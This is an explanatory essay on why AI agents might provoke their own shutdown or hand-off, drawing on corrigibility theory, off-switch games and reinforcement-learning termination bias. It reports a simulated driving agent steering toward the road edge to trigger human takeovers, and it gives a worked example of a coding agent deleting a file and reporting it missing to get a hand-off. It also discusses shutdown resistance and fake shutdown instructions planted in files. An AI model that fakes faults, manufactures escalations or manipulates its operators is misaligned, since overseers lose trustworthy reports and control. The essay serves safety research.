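# Incentives for an agent to provoke its own shutdown or hand-off

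## What it means for an agent to provoke its own shutdown or hand-off

People who supervise an artificial agent can usually stop it, override it or take its task away. If the agent scores better when somebody stops it than when it carries on, it may misbehave, feign difficulty or raise false alarms until somebody does. Most writing on the subject is about the opposite concern, that a capable agent will resist being stopped.

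*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) gives an example from simulated driving. A human expert sat at the wheel while an agent trained, ready to take over before a crash. In one version, trained without a penalty for takeovers, the agent learned to steer straight for the edge of the road. The human then took over, and the human's good driving raised the score that the agent was learning to increase. When the agent later drove alone, it kept leaving the road.

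### Agents, rewards and interventions

An *agent* is a program that observes its situation, chooses an action, observes what follows and chooses again. Each round is a *timestep*. The agent's *policy* is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed, and a *reward* is a number it receives after an action. *Reinforcement learning* is a family of training methods that adjust the policy by trial and error to increase total reward. Training is often divided into *episodes*. In each one, the agent starts from some initial position and acts until an ending condition is met. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes small grid worlds built for safety tests, in which the agent loses one point per timestep, gains 50 on reaching a goal cell, and has at most 100 timesteps. The lost point is meant to make the agent hurry. Because each extra timestep takes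 a point off the total reward, the length of an episode matters when it can end in more than one way.

Words like "want" and "prefer" are shorthand here. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, suggests that readers who dislike them can imagine an agent that acts as if it wanted something, as a chess program acts as if it wanted checkmate. The driving agent did not need a concept of humans or trickery to end up at the road edge.

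The *operator* is whoever has the authority and the means to step in, such as a safety driver, a developer or an engineer on call. An *intervention* is any act by which the operator stops the agent, overrides it or takes over its task. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) treats stopping as an institutional practice, in which somebody must hold the power to stop a system and must act on some kind of evidence. An agent that can shape that evidence can therefore influence the stop without operating the stop control itself.

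Interventions take three forms:

- A *permanent shutdown* ends the agent's operation for good.
- A *temporary pause* suspends the agent's own policy for a while. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, model the interruption as a different policy that the operator imposes, for example stepping back from a cliff or standing still.
- A *hand-off* transfers the unfinished task to a person or to another system.

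What an agent could gain depends on whether it provokes a permanent shutdown, a pause or a hand-off. It can do nothing more after a permanent shutdown, but it may have work to return to after a pause. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, point out that an agent seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop anyone from permanently disabling it while it was dormant. The gain from a hand-off depends largely on who gets the credit for the finished job. The driving agent provoked short, repeated hand-offs, and the human's good driving counted in its favour.

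Interventions can also change what an agent learns when the operator doesn't intend them to. Orseau and Armstrong describe a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and the operator then shuts the robot down and carries it in, which earns the robot nothing. The operator still wants the outside boxes fetched, but the shutdowns lower the average reward for outdoor work to 0.5, so the robot has more incentive to stay in and sort. If being shut down earned more than working, the same learning process would lead the robot to go out in the rain and be shut down.

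### Four requests that look alike

An *escalation* is a hand-off, or a request for a decision, that the agent itself starts. Suppose a company assigns a coding agent to move its customer records into a new database. After an hour, the agent stops and reports that it cannot continue without a person. Several different sequences of events could have led the agent to send the message the operator sees.

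An agent makes a *warranted request* when it really needs help. For example, a job may require a rule for merging duplicate customers that nobody has written down, and a wrong guess would corrupt the records. A good agent asks in this situation, but many agents don't. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) withheld information that agents needed and measured whether they noticed. The models passed 75–89% of the tasks when they had complete information, but only 4–24% when they had to decide whether to ask. Any attempt to discourage needless escalation has to take this result into account, because agents in this test failed more often by not asking than by asking needlessly.

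An agent may also make a *mistaken request*, handing off a job it could have finished because it underestimates its own ability. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that some language models systematically overestimate their accuracy while others underestimate it, and that the direction varies with the model and the subject. The underconfident models hand off decisions they could have made themselves. The agent need not gain anything from such a request.

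An agent can also simply *overuse* questions. The merging rule is in the company's documentation, but the agent asks about it anyway, along with twenty other things, because asking has no downside for the agent and the answer might help. Every question is honest, but the operator still ends up doing much of the work that the agent was supposed to take over. *HiL-Bench* guards against this "question spam" by scoring precision (roughly, how many of the agent's questions were worth asking) together with recall (how many of the necessary questions it asked), since scoring recall alone would favour an agent that never stopped asking.

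Finally, the agent may create, exaggerate or fake the apparent grounds for an escalation, which makes it a *manufactured escalation*. For example, the agent might delete a configuration file and then report it missing, report a file missing when it is still there, or describe a trivial warning as a serious fault. The driving agent did something close to this without sending a message, by creating the danger that made the human act. *HAIM-DRL* (2024) reports the same behaviour in a later driving method when its designers removed the part of the training that discouraged takeovers.

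The agent's own account of its reasons will not settle which history is true. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, used a separate model to sort the reasons that language models gave for failing to stop on request, and they caution that these labels do not establish the underlying motive. It is more informative to change what the agent gets from an intervention, keep the task the same, and see whether the behaviour changes.

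If the merging rule is missing, a well-behaved agent will keep asking regardless of the reward for doing so. Mistaken requests should also persist, because they come from bad estimates, which better calibration would fix. Overuse and manufactured escalation should both shrink as soon as the agent is penalized for asking, but an operator can look for a difference between them. Less overuse means fewer messages about the same underlying problems, while less manufactured escalation means fewer problems, such as files vanishing or the car leaving the road.

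In the driving work, the agent that Li and colleagues penalized for triggering takeovers reached its destination in 83% of test runs. The agent trained without the penalty reached it in none, although the researchers trained that version only once.

Penalizing questions is an imperfect test because it also deters some necessary ones, so a drop in requests does not prove that the lost requests were unnecessary. Many agents also have a policy fixed by training, which cannot respond to a new payoff until somebody retrains it. Language models are a partial exception, since an operator can describe the new payoff in the instructions, but then a change in behaviour may reflect obedience to the instructions as much as the payoff itself. An agent may also be unsure of itself and do better by asking, in which case the payoff explains part of its behaviour and poor self-knowledge explains the rest.

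### The requirement not to cause shutdown

Theorists usually study the problem with an imaginary shutdown button. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) sets out conditions that a stoppable agent's goals must meet. Among other things, the goals must give the agent no incentive to prevent the button from being pressed, to press it, or to cause someone else to press it. In Thornley's later, more compact statement, the agent shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

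Thornley also makes "prevent" and "cause" precise. Suppose the agent believes that the chance of a press is *g* if it leaves the button alone. One other action would lower the chance to *f*, and another would raise it to *h*. An agent that reliably takes the action leading to *f* is *shutdown-averse* in that situation, and one that reliably takes the action leading to *h* is *shutdown-seeking*. For example, if *g* is 10%, an agent that starts an argument with its operator because this raises the chance to 60% is shutdown-seeking, even if it never touches the button.

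An agent that tries to get itself shut down can be dangerous, as Soares and colleagues explain. The shutdown button exists so that programmers can halt an agent that behaves badly. If the agent values shutdown enough and cannot reach the button itself, it may deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it, and shutting it down afterward does not undo that harm.

Researchers have given much less attention to the requirement that an agent not cause its shutdown than to the requirement that it not prevent it. Orseau and Armstrong put seeking in parentheses when they state their aim, an agent that will not learn to "prevent (or seek!)" interruption. Leike and colleagues ask for agents that "neither seek nor avoid interruptions", but their test can detect only avoidance. The path to the goal runs through a cell that has a 50% chance of trapping the agent until the episode ends, and a button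 off the direct path disables the trap. An agent that presses the button fails. An agent has no reason to seek the trap, because a trapped agent loses a point per timestep and never reaches the goal. Perez, surveying the theory from a legal perspective, mentions in passing that an agent might cause its shutdown button to be pressed, and calls this a "perverse variant" of resistance.

Recent work on language models has the same slant. Biyani and colleagues ran 63,000 tests in which they inserted a shutdown request into a record of an agent's work, and their main measure was how often seven models failed to stop. In a smaller experiment, they tested whether agents stop too readily by hiding fake shutdown instructions in files and query results that the agents read. Gemini 3.1 Pro halted in 26 of 32 such cases. Obeying fake instructions is a fault, but it differs from provoking a shutdown, because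 the agents did nothing to bring the instructions about.

The imbalance is understandable because, as Soares and colleagues argue, an agent achieves more of almost any goal by continuing to run. Resistance therefore looks like the default danger, and self-caused shutdown like a special case. But whether that special case arises depends on the agent's rewards, which designers set in many ways. Some writers also doubt that self-caused shutdown is always a fault. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops the requirement that an agent not cause its own shutdown, since an agent heading for catastrophe might do well to encourage it. Goldstein and Robinson, and Conitzer (2026) in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, propose building agents with shutdown as a goal.

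### Why workers are a useful comparison

There is still little direct evidence about agents that provoke interventions, but workers have faced a similar arrangement for much longer. A warehouse worker with a bad back can get relief from the job through sick leave or a disability benefit, and may be paid for idle hours when the conveyor breaks down. The employer, insurer or government that sets the terms cannot observe the pain directly. It sees a claim and some evidence, much as the operator sees a message from the coding agent. Governments and firms have changed the terms many times, by raising sick pay or tightening a medical test, and researchers have recorded how workers responded. These changes repeat the experiment on the payoff on a far larger scale than anyone has tried with agents.

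Economists call the central problem *moral hazard*, a change in behaviour that occurs because someone else bears the consequences of a bad outcome. It doesn't require a lie. A worker with a cold shows moral hazard if they stay at home on full pay but would have gone to work had the day off been unpaid. So does a worker who takes less care around the conveyor because the firm pays for stoppages. In the simulated car, the human expert bore the burden of each takeover. Li and colleagues added a penalty that moved some of that burden back to the agent.

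The strength of this incentive depends partly on the *replacement rate*, the benefit a worker receives while not working as a share of the wage. A worker who earns 100 a day and receives 80 on sick leave has a replacement rate of 0.8. For an agent, the wage corresponds to the *continuation value*, the reward it can expect if it carries on with the task, and the benefit corresponds to the *stopping value*, the reward it receives if an intervention happens. An agent that can expect 10 points from finishing and 8 from a hand-off also has a replacement rate of 0.8. The ratio makes sense only when both values are positive. An agent that loses a point per timestep in a grid world may have only losses ahead of it, and then one has to compare the two values directly.

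Most benefits also have a *gate*, a test that claimants must pass before they are paid, such as a doctor's certificate or a medical examination. An operator who reads the logs before accepting a hand-off is also applying a gate. Any gate that relies on imperfect evidence produces two kinds of error. A *false acceptance* grants relief to someone who does not need it, and a *false refusal* denies it to someone who does. Unless the evidence improves, a stricter gate generally reduces false acceptances but increases false refusals. With the coding agent, a false acceptance wastes an engineer's afternoon and, if the agent is still learning, may reward whatever it did to get the hand-off. A false refusal sends an agent that lacks the merging rule back to work on the customer records.

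## When provoking an intervention pays

In the standard model of this incentive, from Soares and colleagues, the agent takes a first action and then observes whether the programmers press the shutdown button. It then takes a second action, which may be to shut down. The agent knows how likely each first action is to lead to a press, and it picks the first action with the highest expected score.

If nobody presses the button, the agent scores whatever its task is worth. If somebody does, it scores a fixed high amount for shutting down and a lower amount for doing anything else. Any gap between the two amounts is enough to make the agent shut down and get the high amount, which is its stopping value. Adding 1,000 to both amounts wouldn't change how the agent behaves after a press, but it could completely change what the agent does beforehand, because the agent would be comparing a much larger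 stopping value with the same task.

Soares and colleagues prove two theorems about when an agent prefers to influence whether its button is pressed. Theorem 1 concerns actions that sacrifice some task value to make a press less likely, such as deceiving the programmers or blocking their way to the button. The agent prefers such an action to simply working if the stopping value is low enough. Under Theorem 2, if the stopping value is high enough, the agent prefers an action that sacrifices some task value to make a press more likely. That action may be deliberate harm if harm gets the button pressed.

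Not every action of this kind is manipulative. An agent might take extra care to ensure that a program it has written also obeys shutdown commands, and might reassure the programmers by doing so. An agent that spends time reporting its own fault makes a press more likely by being honest. The theorems describe what the agent gains, so somebody still has to judge whether the action was legitimate.

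### The threshold

The proof of Theorem 1 contains a formula for how low is too low, and the same algebra shows how high is too high. Let *v* be the continuation value, *s* the stopping value and *p* the chance of a press if the agent just gets on with its work. Provoking the programmers costs *x* in task value and raises the chance of a press to *p* + *d*. The agent's expected scores are:

- working normally: (1 − *p*) × *v* + *p* × *s*
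- provoking: (1 − *p* − *d*) × (*v* − *x*) + (*p* + *d*) × *s*

Subtracting one from the other, provoking is better when *d* × (*s* − *v*) is greater than (1 − *p* − *d*) × *x*. The left side is the extra chance of a press times what the agent gains by swapping its task for the stopping value. The right side is the expected cost, which the agent bears only if no press follows, since after a press its task score no longer counts. Dividing by *d* gives the threshold:

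*s* > *v* + (1 − *p* − *d*) × *x* / *d*

Suppose the task is worth 10, the chance of a press is 10%, and the agent can raise that chance to 50% at a loss of 1. Then *v* = 10, *p* = 0.1, *d* = 0.4 and *x* = 1, and the threshold for the stopping value is 10 + 0.5/0.4 = 11.25. The agent therefore has an incentive to provoke a press if the stopping value is 12, but not if it is 10.

If the task goes badly and its remaining value falls to 6, the threshold falls to 7.25. The stopping value of 10, which was safe at the start, now makes provocation worthwhile, even though nobody has changed the rewards.

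| Continuation value | Stopping value | Score from working normally | Score from provoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10.0 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 12 | 10.2 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6.4 | 7.5 |

Soares and colleagues describe this danger in words. An agent may start out indifferent to shutdown, lose expected task value along the way, and then cause its own shutdown to avoid the loss. This is awkward for an operator because the agent has most to gain from a false alarm when its task is going badly, which is also when a real request for help is most likely.

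The threshold is never below *v* as long as the agent loses something by provoking, so in this model a replacement rate below 1 never makes provocation worthwhile. This holds only if the continuation value is net of everything the agent loses by carrying on, including any points lost per timestep. The exact formula also depends on when the agent incurs the loss from provoking. If provoking uses up something that counts against the agent whether or not the press comes, the last term becomes *x*/*d* and the threshold in the first example rises from 11.25 to 12.5.

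Preventing a press has a threshold too. Suppose the agent could give up 1 unit of value to remove the 10% chance of a press entirely. It would gain from doing so only if the stopping value were below 0, so it leaves the button alone at any stopping value between 0 and 11.25. That range gives a designer who can't estimate the task's value exactly ample room for error. But if the agent had to give up only 0.1 for either kind of manipulation, the safe range would shrink to between 9 and 10.125. Soares and colleagues note in a footnote that the less the agent has to give up to manipulate the button, the closer the stopping value has to be to the value of the task. More capable agents would probably have to give up less.

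Designers can reduce the incentive for manipulation by making it require more resources. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) models an agent that makes cars and can press or disable its own button. When doing either means making fewer cars, the lost production discourages both. The paper suggests building the agent and the button so that reaching the button takes substantial physical resources. This helps less when the agent acts through people, since annoying or alarming an operator may take very few resources. *x* also includes only the agent's own losses, so it leaves out damage to anyone else unless the designers have put that damage in the agent's score.

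An operator can also look for provocation and punish it. Suppose the operator catches it with probability *q* and charges a penalty *F*, whether or not an intervention followed. The threshold becomes:

*s* > *v* + ((1 − *p* − *d*) × *x* + *q* × *F*) / *d*

In the last row of the table, provoking an intervention gains the agent 1.1 points, so the expected penalty *q* × *F* must exceed 1.1. A penalty of 4.5 is enough if the operator catches one case in four, but it must exceed 22 if the operator catches one in twenty. If the operator sometimes mistakes honest requests for fakes, large penalties also deter honest requests.

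Soares and colleagues are sceptical of penalties for a different reason. They argue that if an agent wants to mislead its programmers about its goals, a penalty for deception would make it search for ways of influencing them that fall outside the definition of deception. Similarly, an agent that loses points for deleting files could provoke an intervention by letting the disk fill up instead. They would rather remove the incentive than penalise particular ways of acting on it. Utility indifference, the best-known attempt to do this, adjusts the stopping value to match the value of the task.

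### Any preference for the pressed outcome can be enough

Thornley reaches a similar conclusion without assigning numbers to outcomes. The agent's attempts to prevent or cause a press affect nothing but the chance of one. Thornley's First Theorem needs six assumptions about the agent:

- Its preference between two prospects does not depend on what else is on offer.
- If it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
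- It prefers A to B exactly when it prefers a higher chance of A, with B otherwise, to a lower one.
- Shifting probability between prospects that it likes equally makes no difference to it.
- It thinks at least one step ahead and judges each action by what it predicts will follow.
- It does not care, for its own sake, whether it has tried to tamper with the button.

Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the pressed outcome will reliably try to cause the press, and one that prefers the unpressed outcome will reliably try to prevent it. This follows because the agent looks ahead and so treats each choice as a gamble between the two outcomes. It likes better chances of what it prefers, so it takes the gamble most favourable to its preferred outcome. In this setting the agent loses nothing by tampering, so *x* = 0 in the formula. The threshold then drops to *v*, and the slightest preference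 is enough.

Thornley's Second Theorem implies that a designer can rarely make an agent indifferent between stopping and continuing if the agent can rank any two prospects. For example, a research agent's run may be short or long and may turn up zero to five facts. Among runs of the same length, the agent always prefers more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, and the agent can be indifferent in at most six of them. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one run to the other and so has a reason to interfere with the button. The same problem appeared when the task's value fell from 10 to 6, because a fixed stopping value can match only one continuation value.

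Tampering usually requires an agent to give something up, but Thornley's Third Theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes do it anyway. Suppose the research agent would rather find five facts today and shut down tomorrow than find five today and three tomorrow. Suppose it would also rather find five today and three tomorrow than six today and one tomorrow. It must then prefer five facts today and a shutdown tomorrow to six today and one tomorrow, so it will give up a fact today to bring about a shutdown tomorrow. Patience is hard to do without, because an agent that never gave up anything now for more later would be useless for most work.

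The sixth assumption looks the easiest to break, since developers could try training the agent to dislike tampering. Thornley answers that "tampering" is a complicated concept, and that with present methods nobody could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough to hold in every likely situation. Thorstad thinks the assumption fails more readily, because an agent that cares about what people want will not be indifferent between helping and obstructing them when they have asked it to shut down.

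Thorstad also points out that a shutdown request carries information. An agent that hears one should think it more likely that carrying on would be disastrous, and so may come to prefer shutdown. The First Theorem then predicts that the agent will help bring the shutdown about, and it would be odd to call this a malfunction. Both points assume an agent that already gives weight to human wishes, so they offer little reassurance about one that prefers the pressed outcome because of a badly chosen number.

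### How a gate creates a reason to fake

So far we have taken *d*, the extra chance of an intervention, as given, but in practice it depends on the operator's gate. Suppose that for the coding agent from earlier, finishing the database job is now worth 6 and a hand-off is worth 10.

If the engineer on call accepts every hand-off, the agent gets 10 just by asking. It has no reason to delete a configuration file first, since that would reduce its reward and the request would succeed anyway. The agent therefore hands off too often, though every request may be honest.

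*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives a small worked example in which a machine can collect a reward by shutting down. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine tries to serve a person's goals while still learning what they are. The machine in Carey's game has a 10% chance of a programming error that reverses part of its reward. It obeys any shutdown order it receives, but it can act so that no order reaches it, and the faulty version does this. To counter this, the designers attach a large reward to shutting down. The machine then shuts down whether or not it is faulty, and the person gets nothing from it. If the machine had been unable to avoid shutdown orders, the person could have expected 0.9 points without any such reward.

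Now suppose the engineer gets tired of the agent's requests and takes over only when the logs show a fault. The database job is running smoothly, so a plain request fails and the agent keeps its 6 points. Deleting the file lowers its score by 1 point but convinces the engineer to take over 40% of the time. The agent's expected score is then 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, which beats 6. The engineer's new rule stops the honest requests but gives the agent a reason to cause a fault.

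With these numbers, faking a fault gives the agent a higher expected score than finishing the job whenever the fake works more than one time in five. If the engineer's checks let through only one fake in ten, the expected score from faking drops to 5.5, and the agent does better to finish the job. Adding a weak gate can encourage faking, because without a gate there is nothing to fake. A strict enough gate removes the incentive, but probably also rejects more real faults. A gate that relies on evidence the agent cannot alter, such as a log on a separate machine, brings *d* close to zero without having to be harsh on real faults.

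If finishing the task is worth 10 to the agent and a hand-off is worth 6, the agent has no reason to fake trouble, however weak the gate that controls hand-offs. Provoking an intervention benefits the agent only if stopping is worth more to it than finishing and it can produce the signals that open the gate.

If humans control the shutdown button and press it when they see bad behaviour, an agent that prefers to be shut down has a reason to cause harm deliberately, as Soares and colleagues warn. If the agent could press the button itself, it would not need to hurt anyone, but it would shut down without doing any work.

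*Multi-dimensional Test Design* (2025) summarises a result by Perez-Richet and Skreta about applicants who can, with some effort, tamper with a test's inputs. The examiner's best response is to set the pass mark above the level that would truly qualify someone, so that even qualified applicants have to make some effort to pass. Under such a test, an agent with a genuine problem may have to exaggerate it to be believed, so signs of exaggeration do not show an operator that the problem is unreal.

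How far to trust evidence also depends on what the person being tested has to lose. *Dynamic Test Design* (2026) analyses an employer who tests a worker over time, when the worker can manipulate the results. Tests that can only reveal failure suit cases where an unsuitable worker has a low continuation value and so loses little by failing, while tests that can only reveal success suit cases where that value is high and there is less to gain by passing. By the same reasoning, an engineer has more reason to believe a fault report from an agent with valuable work still ahead of it than from one whose task has gone badly.

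The employer in this analysis also can't commit to future tests, and testing that made sense at the start may stop being worth the trouble as evidence builds up. An engineer who has found fifty fault reports in a row to be genuine may well stop reading the logs, and will then miss the next fake report.

### When the gain comes from what the human knows

An agent can also gain from an intervention for a good reason. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off is worth 0, and the plan is worth an amount that only the human knows.

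Suppose the coding agent has guessed at a rule for merging duplicate customers. It thinks there is an 80% chance that the rule is right, with a value of 10, and a 20% chance that it would corrupt the records, with a value of −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. If the agent waits, the human approves the good rule and stops the bad one, so the average is 8. The gain of 4 comes entirely from the human's knowledge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the plan could be either good or bad.

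One way to tell this gain from the kind in Theorem 2 is to replace the human with a coin toss. If the toss decides whether the agent may proceed, waiting is worth only half of 4, and the agent should act at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the same comparison with lightning, which can also switch a robot off but gives it no information about its plan. An agent with an inflated stopping value would still gain from being switched off by lightning, because its gain doesn't depend on who or what stops it.

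The agent in the off-switch game therefore has no reason to fake trouble. If it falsified the records so that the human always pressed the switch, it would get 0 instead of 8. Waiting is worthwhile only because the human can make an informed decision, and false evidence prevents that.

The gain from waiting for the human shrinks when the human makes mistakes. If the human stops good rules and approves bad ones at the same error rate, waiting beats acting only if that rate is below one in three. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. If the human is unreliable enough and the robot expects its own plan to do harm, the robot's best choice is to switch itself off.

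The human may also know less than the agent about part of the problem. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has some code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs the old or the new operating system, and only the assistant knows which system the code was written for. New-system code crashes the old system, while old-system code merely fails on the new one and does little damage. If the assistant always waits for approval, its knowledge goes unused and the pair can average at most 1 point. If it runs old-system code at once and waits only with new-system code, they average 1.75. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the assistant knows, and never needs to defer if the assistant knows everything the human knows.

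These results assume there is no penalty for using the human's attention. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds one and lets the agent decide at every step whether to ask. In its grid world, entering lava deducts 50 points from the score that the agent and human share, while a question and the human's oversight deduct 0.1 each. Early in training, the agent asked about half the time and still entered lava in roughly 15% of cases. By the end, it asked 28.2% of the time and never entered lava.

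Overman and Bayati also prove a guarantee for some games where the two scores differ. If being asked never benefits the human except through its effect on their shared outcome, then the human does not lose whenever the agent gains by asking less. The guarantee doesn't cover asking more. If being asked burdens only the human, the agent can gain by asking more while the human ends up worse off. The gain from needless asking disappears only if the agent's score includes that burden, as it did in the grid world.

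Even a well-designed agent may not defer as these models predict. Neth (2025) argues in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that the agent might not value learning, or might value it but doubt that deferring will teach it what people want. Carey's faulty machine was uncertain about the person's goals, as the theory recommends, but its error made it favour the harmful action whichever goal was true, so nothing the person told it could change its choice.

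## How reinforcement learning teaches an agent to end or hand off its task

The agents in these models calculate what an intervention is worth before they provoke one, but a trained agent can learn the same behavior without that calculation. Early in training its actions are close to random, and some of them end an episode or bring in a human. If those episodes score better than the rest, the training algorithm makes the actions that led to the ending or hand-off more likely. After enough repetitions the agent takes those actions reliably, although nobody gave it the goal of stopping. Much therefore depends on what the designers record, starting with the score when an episode ends.

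### When ending scores zero

Once an episode ends, the agent receives no more rewards, so it scores zero from then on, a value designers often don't choose deliberately. Ending the episode is therefore worse than continuing for an agent that was gaining points, but better for one that was losing them.

Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and the agent loses 1 point per step and earns 30 points if it succeeds at the end. It can also end the episode at the outset and score 0. If its chance of success is *q*, its expected score from continuing is 30*q* − 20, which is above zero only if *q* is more than two thirds. The expected score is 7 at *q* = 0.9 and −5 at *q* = 0.5. A well-trained agent will therefore continue with easy tasks but quit hard ones at the outset.

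The two-thirds threshold depends on the rewards and penalties the designers happened to choose, though an operator might see the agent's behaviour as good judgement about its own limits. If the designers halve the penalty per step because the agent seems too hasty, the threshold drops to one third, even though the task is worth no more than before.

Stopping may also become the better choice halfway through the task. After 10 steps, continuing has a higher value than stopping as long as *q* is above one third. If the task goes wrong and *q* drops to 0.2, the continuation value is 6 − 10 = −4, while the stopping value is still 0. If the agent can no longer quit by itself, it gains by provoking the operator into stopping it, provided that doing so loses it little enough reward.

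Designers can penalize ending early. A penalty of 10 lowers the threshold at the outset from two thirds to one third. A penalty of 20 removes the threshold, but the agent then keeps working on hopeless tasks that it should have handed to someone else. Designers can also let the losses continue after a stop, as Leike and colleagues did with the trap in their grid world.

Reinforcement-learning programs commonly distinguish a *termination*, after which nothing follows, from a *truncation*, in which something outside the task cuts the episode short. The algorithm counts future reward as zero after a termination, but after a truncation it estimates the reward the agent would have gone on to receive. An operator's stop therefore lets the agent escape expected losses only if the programmer logs it as a termination.

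Martin, Everitt and Hutter prove a general version of this result in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They study AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no real computer could run, and some of its variants. They define death as the point after which the agent receives no observations and takes no actions. The agent's model of the world assigns probabilities to what it might observe next, and these may add up to less than 1. They interpret the shortfall as the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, so probabilities that add up to 0.9 imply a 10% chance of death. They prove that the agent behaves exactly as if death were a state with zero reward forever, even though nobody specified that reward in its design.

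Two further theorems concern an agent that already knows how its environment works. If rewards are never negative, the agent avoids any action that would kill it immediately, as long as some other action has positive value. If all rewards are negative, it takes a fatal action whenever one is available. Shifting the rewards from a range of 0 to 1 down to a range of −1 to 0 is therefore enough to turn a self-preserving agent into a suicidal one. The shift matters because death keeps a value of zero while every other option loses value. Normally, subtracting the same amount from every reward changes nothing, because all options lose equally. Martin and colleagues suggest that designers might use this effect for safety.

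AIXI has to learn about its environment over a single lifetime, and it can never observe its own death. The longer it survives, the closer its estimate of the risk of death gets to zero, even if the risk is real. An agent trained over thousands of episodes has many endings in its training data, so it can learn how to reach one as readily as it learns anything else.

### Termination bias in working algorithms

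*Termination bias* is the tendency of a trained agent to end episodes early because ending scores better than continuing. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two very small tests for it. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states until the tenth step, or move to a third state, which ends the episode. Every state gives the agent 1 point in EarlyTerm+, so it should stay, and takes away 1 point in EarlyTerm−, so it should leave.

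Freire and colleagues gave these tests to imitation-learning algorithms, which don't see the rewards and have to learn from an expert's demonstrations. Three of the programs implemented the same algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). One of them matched the expert in EarlyTerm− and did worse than random in EarlyTerm+. The other two did the reverse. They ran each program from 15 different random starting points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The programmers' choices determined whether the agent stayed or left, regardless of what the expert did.

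They also tested a method that learns a reward from comparisons between pairs of short clips of behaviour. The program compared clips of equal length and ignored early endings, so every clip in these tests looked equally good, and the agent kept its initial random reward function. Some runs matched the expert and others did no better than chance.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (Jena, Agrawal and Sycara, 2020) traces the bias in GAIL to the sign of its reward. GAIL trains a second network to estimate the probability *D* that an action came from the expert, and it gives the agent more reward the higher *D* is. One common formula for this reward, −log(1 − *D*), is never negative, and agents trained with it tend to wander and collect reward without finishing the task. Another, log *D*, is never positive, and it pushes the agent to end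 the episode as quickly as possible.

To test how strong this incentive was, Jena and colleagues fixed *D* at 0.5, so the agent received the same small penalty at every step and learned nothing from the expert. In an empty room with a single goal cell, it still reached the goal every time, because that was the only way to end the episode. Its success rate alone would have suggested that it had learned the task from the demonstrations.

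The agent's behaviour in rooms with more than one exit suggests that it had learned to end the episode rather than complete the task. In one room, opening any of four coloured doors ended the episode, but only the red door counted as success. The agent went to whichever door was nearest. Jena and colleagues report its success rate as 25% in one part of their paper and 38% in another, and picking a door at random would give 25%. The agent never succeeded in another room, where it had to open a red door and then a blue one, and opening the blue door ended the episode.

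Once the second network was learning from the expert again, the information it gained about the task overcame much of the bias. The negative formula then succeeded in 93% of test runs in the room with four doors and 83% in the room with two. A formula that can take either sign, log *D* − log(1 − *D*), raised these rates to 97% and 91%. Each rate comes from only three training runs, so the four-point difference in the four-door room may not mean much.

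Another remedy is to learn a value for the end state instead of leaving it at zero. In the room with four doors, this succeeded only 26% of the time, which Jena and colleagues attribute to the method not distinguishing one ending from another. The same problem could arise with shutdowns. An operator may stop an agent because the job is finished or because something has broken, and if the algorithm gives both the same value, the agent will tend towards whichever it can reach sooner.

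Research on interrupted agents often assumes rewards that give the agent no reason to provoke a stop. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) models an observer, such as a car passenger, who becomes more likely to stop the agent as its annoying actions accumulate. The agent receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and 0 after it is stopped, so it does best by keeping the passenger happy. If the designers subtracted 1 from every reward before the stop but kept the reward afterwards at 0, the car would do best by annoying its passenger into stopping it as quickly as possible.

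### Credit for the human's work

Li and colleagues trained a driving agent with no per-step penalty and no reward from the simulator. Their method, Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO), builds a substitute for the reward from the human's takeovers. At each step the agent proposes an action, and the human either accepts it or takes over. The car therefore follows a *mixed policy*, which combines the agent's accepted actions with the human's actions everywhere else.

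HACO learns a *proxy value function*, an estimate of how good each action is in each situation. When the human takes over, the algorithm raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the action the agent proposed. A second rule passes values back to earlier steps. Li and colleagues point out that the learned values measure the mixed policy, not the agent driving alone. As a result, heading for the edge of the road could get a high value.

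To counter this, HACO charges an *intervention cost* on the first step of each takeover:

*C* = 1 − cos *θ*

Here *θ* is the angle between the agent's action and the human's, each treated as an arrow with steering and acceleration as its coordinates. The cost is 0 if the arrows point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. Suppose the agent steers right by 0.6 and the human steers left by 0.6, while both accelerate by 0.8. The cosine is 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28, so the cost is 1 − 0.28 = 0.72.

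The algorithm also learns to predict future intervention costs, discounting them by 1% per step, so a takeover 50 steps ahead counts for about 60% of its full cost. The agent then maximises the proxy value plus a bonus for varied actions, minus the predicted intervention cost.

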